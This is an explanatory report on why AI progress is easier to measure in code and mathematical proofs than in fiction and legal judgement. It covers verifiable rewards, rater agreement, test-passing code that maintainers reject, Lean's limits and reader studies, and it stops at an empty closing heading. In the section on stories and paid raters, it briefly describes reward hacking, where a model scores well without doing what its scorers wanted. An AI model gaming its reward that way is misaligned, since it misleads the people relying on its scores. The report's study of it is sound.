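# Measuring AI improvement in creative writing and legal judgement, compared with code and proofs

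## What makes an answer checkable

In AI research, evaluation means measuring how well a system does a task, and how hard that is depends mostly on the task. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The evaluator can write a short test that runs the function on a thousand random lists and confirms, in under a second, that each comes back in order with nothing lost or added. Tests can miss faults, but anyone who runs this one on the same function and lists will get the same result.

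A model asked for a short story about a woman clearing out her dead father's house might produce two drafts. In one, she finds a letter that explains why he left the family. In the other, she locks up without opening the desk drawers. Both drafts are the right length and have no spelling mistakes. Somebody has to read them to decide which is better, and a second reader may well pick the other one.

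The sorting function is a verifiable task because an easy, repeatable procedure can mark the result right or wrong. The story is an open-ended task, with many acceptable results of differing quality and no agreed answer key. It lacks ground truth, a correct label or score for checking a reader's verdict.

How easily an answer can be checked doesn't depend only on whether the question has a right answer. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives two examples in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a reaction pathway yields a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it out takes a laboratory. A request for a poem that satisfies a set of formal constraints has no single correct answer, but anyone can quickly check whether a given poem satisfies them.

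The poem may satisfy every constraint and still be dreadful. A lot of open-ended work has some features that can be checked, but the quality people care about lies mostly outside them. *Infinite midwit*, an opinion essay from Experimental History, complains that AI prose in general has faultless grammar and syntax but still lacks whatever makes prose live. An evaluator who scores the checkable features and reports the result as a score for the whole is using a proxy metric, an easy measurement that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure.

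Tasks also differ in how much work it takes to check an answer compared with producing one. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei also points out that people can make answers easier to check by doing some work beforehand. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and a programming exercise is quick to mark with enough test cases.

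### From a check to a training signal

An easy check is at least as useful for building a model as for measuring one. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what the industry now calls reasoning models, and Toner describes how such models are trained. A developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, gives it a problem, and lets it write out reasoning that ends in an answer. A checker marks the answer. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make reasoning like the successful attempts more likely and reasoning like the failures less likely, and the cycle repeats with another problem. This is reinforcement learning, and the mark is the reward. When the mark comes from an automatic check, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

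For mathematics the reward can be extremely simple. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write it as

r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in response y matches the reference answer to problem x, and 0 otherwise.

Nothing else about the response counts, so an elegant derivation and a clumsy one get the same score of 1. When a model acts on a computer, the checker inspects the state in which the model leaves the machine. *UI-Mate* (2026), which concerns models that operate graphical interfaces, requires at minimum that such a checker return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a finished reference state. For the story about the father's house, a blank page can serve as the state that should score 0, but nobody can supply a finished story that everyone must score 1.

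Toner argues that if a person has to grade each attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for, and harder tasks need more specialised graders. Even in the small academic training runs by Yin and colleagues, on a small model, each run used 60 rounds of 1,024 responses, or about 61,000 in all. Each run took roughly three hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors, but a person who spent five minutes grading each response would need more than 5,000 hours.

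A check is still useful after training, because a model can attempt a problem many times and submit the attempt that passes. Toner reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, after making 1,024 attempts at each problem, although OpenAI did not disclose how the final answers were chosen.

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this the verifier's law and names five properties that make a task easier to verify.

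1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond pass or fail.

Most benchmarks lack the fifth, he concedes, but averaging pass-or-fail marks over many problems gives a graded score anyway.

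Wei calls the relation proportional but offers no unit of verifiability, so the law is a rule of thumb. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But his essay also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record of solved benchmarks is almost bound to consist of easy-to-check tasks. It shows that models can solve such tasks, but not how they did on the others, which hardly anyone measured.

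Reports from the field still fit the rule of thumb that AI improves most where answers are easy to check. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted that the leading score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025. They singled out domains with easily verified answers as the ones with striking results. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* of a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Perhaps the most careful wording is in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, an article about remarks by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which reports that code and maths are seeing "more and especially measurable gains" than writing or consulting.

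A larger measured gain in code than in fiction or legal analysis could have two explanations. Models may have improved faster at code because developers could train them harder on it. Or they may have improved at fiction and legal analysis too, but by an amount that current measures can't detect. Probably both are true to some extent, and separating them requires a measure of fiction and legal analysis that is sensitive enough to detect a gain if there is one.

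How wide the gap becomes depends on where else, beyond maths and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how much gains in the automatically graded areas spill over into everything else. These are the two questions in the title of Toner's essay. In 2025, she guessed that developers would find automatic grading for some further areas, a small share of what people want from AI, and that spillover would then be strong enough for modest, hand-made sets of examples to cover a much wider range. She said she was unsure how modest those sets could be. Automatic grading in a new area would also make progress there measurable, because developers can also test the model with the grader they use to train it. Spillover doesn't provide a new way to measure progress, so although a model could become a better novelist as a side effect of learning to program, someone would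 still have to read its novels to find out.

### Why quality resists a score

Writing and legal judgement are hard to score for at least six separate reasons. Some of them have remedies, so it is unhelpful to group them all under the word "subjective", as people tend to do.

1. Many answers are good. A grader who compares a story with a model answer will mark down a fine story that goes another way. Researchers have tried something close to this all the same: *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes earlier work that rewarded open-ended text according to BLEU, a count of the word sequences it shares with a reference text. The same paper observes that attempts to extend verifiable rewards to broader subjects have stuck to answers of around ten words.

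2. Competent judges disagree, even after reading carefully and in good faith. One editor wants the letter in the drawer and another finds it cheap. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, makes the same observation about ordinary workplaces, where people may not agree whether a finished task was done well, and adds that employers struggle to judge human workers in these situations too.

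3. Quality depends on the audience. A memo that serves a litigator preparing for a hearing may be useless to a chief executive who has to decide by Friday whether to settle. The text is the same in both cases.

4. Outcomes come late, and other causes get mixed up in them. A badly drafted contract clause does no harm until there is a dispute, which may be years away or never come. A well-argued case can lose on its facts. A novel's sales depend on the cover, the publicity budget and luck.

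5. Careful reading costs a lot. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read once. Wei notes that checking all the factual statements in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a legal memo is worse, since the checker has to look up each case and see whether it supports the point.

6. Good work sometimes breaks the rules. A sentence fragment is a fault in one story and the best line in another. The most valuable paragraph in a contract may be the one that departs from the standard form. A fixed list of rules handles this badly: the rule is right most of the time, and the exceptions are often the work that a reader would most want to find.

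An evaluator can pay for more reading time, name the intended audience in the instructions, and partly deal with late outcomes by waiting or by using old cases with known endings. Disagreement between competent judges is a more fundamental problem. If two good editors still differ after a long discussion, there may be no fact about which draft is better for a score to capture, only facts about who prefers which draft and how many of them there are.

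### Reliability, validity and agreement by chance

In psychological testing, reliability is how consistent scores stay when the rater or the occasion changes. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose two junior lawyers grade legal memos from 1 to 5. Both like a confident tone and a tidy structure, and neither looks up the citations, so both give a 5 to a memo that rests on a nonexistent case. Their agreement is no evidence that the memo is legally sound. Adding ten graders with the same habits would only make the wrong score more stable, because averaging cancels individual quirks but not a shared bias.

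Low reliability does limit validity, however. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.49 (where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly), a single rater's scores can correlate with true quality at no more than 0.70, the square root of 0.49. So agreement is worth measuring as a precondition for validity.

The raw percentage of agreement flatters the raters, since two people marking at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts that part. Say two lawyers each mark the same 100 memos as acceptable or not:

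| | B: acceptable | B: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: acceptable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: not acceptable | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 memos, so observed agreement is 0.70. Lawyer A accepts half the memos and lawyer B accepts 60%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the memos and both would reject 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which makes 0.50 by chance. Then

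kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The lawyers' kappa was 0.4, which means they achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance can be large. If both lawyers accept 90% of memos, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so a pair who agree on 82 memos out of 100 have a kappa of zero.

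### Scoring without an answer key

One way to score open-ended work is with a rubric, a written list of criteria that are scored separately and then added up. A rubric for a legal memo might give two points for finding the governing statute, one for the correct filing deadline, and one for warning the client about costs. This applies Wei's advance preparation to an open-ended task, because an expert does the hard thinking once and each memo then needs only a series of small checks. Someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights, and a memo can earn every point without being good advice.

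A pairwise comparison asks only which of two outputs is better. Most readers find that easier than deciding whether a story deserves a 7 or an 8, and it avoids the problem of one rater's 7 being another's 5. The share of comparisons that a system wins is its win rate, which means little until one knows the opponent. To put many systems on one scale, evaluators often use the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a positive strength and assumes that

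P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

In the Bradley–Terry model, if A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of the time. Strengths of 30 and 10 predict the same 75%, so only the ratio matters. The ratio describes how often readers choose A, not how much better A's stories are. A 75% win rate could come from a slight improvement that most readers notice, or from a large one that a quarter of them dislike. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores in general may rank two models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Bradley–Terry also gives each system one strength for all readers, so if literary readers prefer A and thriller readers prefer B, the fitted strengths average over that difference.

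Both methods need human readers, who are slow. An LLM judge is a language model that follows written instructions to score or compare outputs in place of a person. Toner notes that it can evaluate almost anything, but its evaluations are not guaranteed to reflect what the people using it care about, such as factual correctness or an expert's view of a legal analysis. A model may still be able to judge work it could not produce, just as Toner can tell a professional logo from an amateur one without being able to design either.

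To build a reward model, developers collect many human preferences between pairs of responses and train a model to predict them, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption. The model can then score any new response, so training can proceed at machine speed on work that has no answer key. The risk is over-optimisation, in which training raises the score until it no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of a deterministic checker is that it avoids this kind of error and can fail only by passing an incorrect answer.

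The choice of reward matters, and Yin and colleagues tried to isolate how much. They used the same method to train copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each. The copy trained on maths problems with an automatic checker reached a 29.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The copy trained on open-ended chat with a reward model reached 61.2%. Both started at 4.3%. On a standard maths test they scored almost the same, 79.8% and 79.2% respectively, which is slight evidence against the idea that an automatic check is what makes a model good at maths, at least at this size. Longer or more heavily formatted answers don't explain the gap on open-ended requests, since a similar gap remained on a second benchmark after a correction for both. But a language model judged the open-ended comparisons in both benchmarks, so the experiment shows that training against one model's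 scores improves ratings from another model. It didn't measure how far human readers would agree with those ratings.

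## What tests and proof checkers do and do not verify

Code and mathematical proofs are the usual examples of verifiable tasks. But a program can pass all its tests and still be unfit to use, and a proof checker can accept a proof of something slightly different from what its author meant. The more often this happens, the less one can trust the measured gains in code and maths, and the size of their apparent lead over writing and law.

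### Code that passes its tests

An experiment in METR's *Research Update* (2025) scored the same AI-written code in two ways. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 requests for changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had already made the changes, in 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for them. An agent (a model that works on a computer by itself) built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted each request without seeing the tests.

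The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR then had reviewers read the code from one randomly chosen run per task and judge whether the project could merge it (add it to the main version) without substantial further work. None of the 15 runs they reviewed met that standard, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
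|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or poor | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 | 2 |

One solution, a function for cutting a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, passed all 26 tests and behaved just like the human version. But the agent had duplicated what an existing function in the project already did, and had left out the documentation. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the human's returned nothing. The request didn't specify what the function should return, and no test checked it.

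METR estimated that each solution that passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole job, but it calls these estimates very rough. A program can find formatting errors in a second, and the tests missed them only because formatting was not part of the score. Brittle or long-winded code is harder to check because somebody has to read it. Both projects are stricter than most, and the people who judged the code were not the projects' maintainers.

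METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), did use maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, each solution must pass some tests that failed before the fix and others that already passed. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The changes came from five models, the newest from September 2025, and the maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for the maintainers' inconsistency:

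adjusted score = share of the model's changes that maintainers accept / 0.68.

A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers mistakenly reject good AI changes about as often as good human ones.

Even after the correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the problem at all. The tests seem to reject valid fixes only rarely, so a change that fails them is very probably bad. In a small extra sample of solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, maintainers found a valid fix for only one problem.

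Unlike human developers, the models had one attempt each and no feedback. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults. The models are also more than a year old, so the figure of one half may well be out of date.

The study provides weaker evidence about the speed of improvement. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The tests clearly overstated how much usable code these models produced, but they may still have measured the rate of improvement reasonably well.

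### What Lean certifies

Tests try a program on some inputs, while a mathematical proof has to cover every case. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which doesn't always work. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that after referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof about the tightest way to pack spheres and could not certify all of it, Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

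The tool that most mathematicians now use for this is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. It is a programming language for writing both theorems and proofs. A careful check goes roughly like this:

1. A person or a model writes the statement of the theorem in Lean. The statement relies on definitions, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library that Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts at over two million lines.
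2. A person or a model writes the proof. Lean treats the statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and the proof as a program that has to produce an object of that type.
3. The kernel, a small piece of code at the centre of Lean, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof.
4. The reader has Lean list the axioms that the proof rests on. This exposes any use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and any added axiom that simply assumes the result.
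5. A separately written kernel checks the proof again, in case the original has a bug.

Lean has had such bugs, and Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one, but two kernels written by different people are unlikely to share the same bug. Mathematicians now trust the procedure with proofs that nobody can read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

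A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. The Xena Project gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

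That slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. Suppose a mathematician wrongly defines a "special" number, so that no number fits the definition. Then "every special number is even" and "every special number is odd" are both true, because there are no special numbers to contradict them, and Lean will certify proofs of both.

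Reading a formal statement is usually much less work than reading a proof. Taylor, a mathematician who says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that his own papers had the right statements. Some statements are much harder to read. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has now proved in Lean, needs about 5,600. The Xena Project post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions for the classification, and it considers the completed proof the best evidence that they were right.

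*The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, describes an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six different kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved.

The written proof that accompanies a Lean proof may also be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put the argument into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in the Lean version, and Lean accepted it. Lean had verified the theorem, but the original written proof was still wrong.

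Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five because it uses a different method. The researchers don't say the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result holds either way, but anyone who wants to learn the paper's method has to check the paper separately.

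A certificate also doesn't show that a result is new or worth having. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that the site's owner didn't know of a solution. Lean would have accepted those proofs whether or not they were new.

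### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it thought significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from late in the paper. OpenAI supplied the code to go with the papers and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, but a hurried reader could easily assume that Lean had checked a paper's main result.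 The Xena Project expects the remaining checks on the code to succeed, but says that in many cases nobody has done them yet.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements in some of them. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code, as one would expect if the checker works, because a wrong sign that breaks an argument also stops the proof from compiling. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable and worries mainly about the ones without Lean verification.

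Mathematicians had to read everything else themselves. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing was AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the papers he saw cited other people's work better than before. Measuring the model's progress in mathematics from this release means choosing between counting manuscripts, counting certified theorems and asking specialists which results they care about. The three would give very different totals, and only the count of certified theorems relies on machine checking.

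### Who agrees on the specification

Tests and proof checkers both check a result against a specification, a precise description of what the result has to be. A programmer might prove in Lean that the earlier sorting function's output is always in order. But a function that always returns an empty list also meets that specification, because an empty list is in order. The programmer also has to require that the function neither drops nor adds items. This requirement is easy to miss, but once someone points it out, programmers will agree that the first specification was incomplete.

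Similarly, mathematicians can overlook the zero in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they don't disagree about it once they've seen it. By contrast, the maintainers in METR's study could rely on tests for only part of what they wanted. They had to judge the rest themselves, and they rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted.

In writing and law, people disagree about the specification itself. A rubric for a legal memo is a specification, and two graders can apply it identically while a senior lawyer at the same firm thinks it rewards the wrong things. In the story about the dead father's house, a program could probably confirm that the woman never opens the desk drawers. Two editors would accept that result and still disagree about whether she should have opened them.

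## Stories read by trained writers, ordinary readers and paid raters

To measure whether models are getting better at fiction, a researcher has to decide whose opinion of a story counts. Novelists and writing teachers have the most practice at judging prose, but ordinary readers buy most of the books. AI companies also pay people to score text by written rules. Different groups can reach opposite verdicts on the same passages, so a claim that AI fiction has improved means little unless we know who judged it.

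### Fourteen yes-or-no questions

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tested whether trained writers would agree about a story if they all answered the same questions. They began with the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, an established psychological test that scores people's ideas for fluency (how many there are), flexibility (how much they vary), originality and elaboration (how much detail they have). Eight people with writing credentials, including novelists, university teachers and screenwriters, proposed ways to look for these qualities in a short story. The researchers turned the proposals into 14 yes-or-no questions, called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW). A story's score is the number of yes answers.

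In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) quotes four of the questions, including whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate, and whether it works on more than one level of meaning. She describes the list as a rubric for *New Yorker*-style short stories, and a thriller reader might well want a different one.

Ten other experts then read 48 stories averaging about 1,400 words. Professional authors had written 12 of them, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had each written 12 more on the same plots. Three experts answered all 14 questions for every story, giving about 2,000 answers. They answered yes to 84.7% of the questions about the professional stories. For the AI stories, the share ranged from 9% for ChatGPT to 30% for Claude.

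The experts agreed only moderately on single questions, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.41 (a version of kappa for more than two raters). Their total scores correlated at 0.69, which the researchers took as support for adding the answers up. But the professional stories scored so far above the others that experts who could only tell the two kinds apart would still have produced a high correlation. Measuring progress requires separating two models of similar ability, which is harder.

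The researchers also expanded the questions into detailed instructions and gave them to the three language models. The models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts', and none of the models correlated positively. Sun's essay, by contrast, says that both human and LLM judges show a high level of consensus. Newer automatic judges do better, though less so on style. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which presents a system for writing long fiction, compared an automatic judge's scores for 15 stories with those of human readers. The rank correlation was 0.55 for overall scores and 0.38 for style and creativity. The human readers also differed from each other on style and creativity, by an average of 9 points out of 100.

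### Two groups of readers, the same passages

In a later study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same texts to expert and ordinary readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were working towards a Master of Fine Arts degree. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They were paid $75 per passage and had no time limit. Their instructions contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and a summary of a real passage whose content they had to cover. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, producing 150 human passages.

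GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and wrote 50 passages each. The researchers call this in-context prompting. They also tried fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages. They left out of the training the passage that the human writers had to imitate.

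Readers saw a human and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers served as the expert judges, three to a pair, and never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies study participants. About 20 of them judged each pair. The two groups made 10,920 choices in total.

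The paper reports the results as odds ratios, in which a value above 1 favours the AI. These are easy to misread. The ratio divides the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human one. Since the reader must choose one or the other, the second number is just the first turned upside down, and so

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²,

where p is the AI's win rate. A win rate of 74% gives (0.74 / 0.26)² = 8.1, which looks much more dramatic. In the table, the win rates for the fine-tuned models are the paper's own, and those for the prompted models follow from the formula.

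| AI text and question | Trained writers: odds ratio | AI win rate | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

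On quality, trained writers preferred the human prose to the prompted models' prose almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI prose. Its share of preferences rose by 31 percentage points among trained writers and 13 among general readers. An evaluator who asked only general readers would have seen the smaller gain and missed the reversal among trained writers. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning covered only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models.

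The trained writers' votes on the quality of the fine-tuned passages split 58 to 42, but the writers mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won. Their kappa was 0.67, which at that win rate means that two of them chose the same passage about 84% of the time. Two general readers did so about 63% of the time, when chance alone would give 58%. The general readers had a clear preference as a group, and 20 votes a pair are enough to detect it, but one reader's vote was a poor predictor of another's.

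Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this lower agreement, since ordinary readers have varied tastes. Carelessness could also lower agreement, although the researchers screened out people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations. Carelessness can't explain the preference, because careless votes would split evenly between human and AI writing.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the reasons the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices, which help to explain why the groups differed. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning. Both groups were choosing the better-written passage, but they judged it by different criteria.

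Chakrabarty and Dhillon also counted the expert verdicts by majority vote. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the pairs with prompted models by that count, compared with about 73% of individual votes. A majority vote exaggerates a preference, so two studies that count votes differently can seem to disagree even if their readers had similar preferences.

The trained writers disliked recognisably AI style, among other things. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, general readers didn't penalise those that Pangram rated more machine-like, but the trained writers chose them less often. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect in the prompted passages and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

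The fine-tuned models had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers had 20 samples. That is a fair test of what a publisher could buy, which suited the researchers' interest in copyright and the book market, but it doesn't compare writing skill on equal terms. The passages were also too short to test plot or character development, and somebody else had supplied the content. The fine-tuned results rest on only 30 AI passages, one for each author, all from a 2024 model. In the paper's count, the AI beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this pools all the readers, and general readers cast seven votes for every one cast by a trained writer.

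The experts' standards may not be fixed either. A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the writers about the AI passages they had preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to question their criteria, or to value the process and intention behind writing more than the finished prose. If they judged the same passages again by these new criteria, they might score them differently.

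### Raters who work to rules

The readers in these experiments could use their own standards, but people who rate text for AI companies sometimes have to follow someone else's. While reporting for *The Atlantic*, Sun talked to a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies human judgements to AI developers. The evaluator's instructions were to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction for "factuality".

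Two raters who count exclamation marks in the same passage should agree perfectly, because the rule replaces an open-ended question about tone with a verifiable one about punctuation. But a flat paragraph with no exclamation marks would outscore a comic monologue that needs five. Sun's example comes from one rater, so it can't show how common such rules are. A developer who trained a model on those grades would get one that uses fewer exclamation marks, whether or not its tone improved.

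RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* (2026) quotes the conclusion of Sun's *Atlantic* essay of 17 March 2026, that developers engineer models to be "rule-following teacher's pets that always have the right answer in hand". Sun thinks that, of the obstacles to good AI writing, the difficulty of evaluating it is perhaps the easiest to overcome, because companies could pay people with better taste to write the rubrics. The other obstacles she names are that good writing is not a business priority and that it needs experience of real life.

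RM Compare, which sells software for pairwise comparison by human judges and so has a commercial interest, disagrees about rubrics. It argues that rubrics favour what is easy to describe and count, and that a community of experts can create its own ground truth by comparing whole pieces of work until a stable scale emerges. But Chakrabarty and colleagues' results show that such a scale depends heavily on who is judging. On the prompted passages, the trained writers would have placed human prose well ahead, while the general readers would have placed the AI slightly ahead.

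A mixed panel doesn't remove the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected ratings from professors, students and people outside universities to establish a "ground truth" (the quotation marks are the paper's). If those groups want different things from a story, the average rating depends on how many people from each group took part. Participants could read in English or Italian, and the study used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to translate the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was judging sentences worded by AI.

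When forced-choice comparisons are used for training, a rater who finds both passages bad must still choose one, and the less bad passage becomes the example to follow. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) warns that feedback from uncalibrated people on subjective tasks such as writing can lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the scorers wanted. The paper defines good writing mainly by the absence of peculiar words, clichés, needless ornament and an oversweet, polished tone. A story can avoid all these faults and still be boring, though raters can probably agree on faults more easily than on merits.

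### What a label changes

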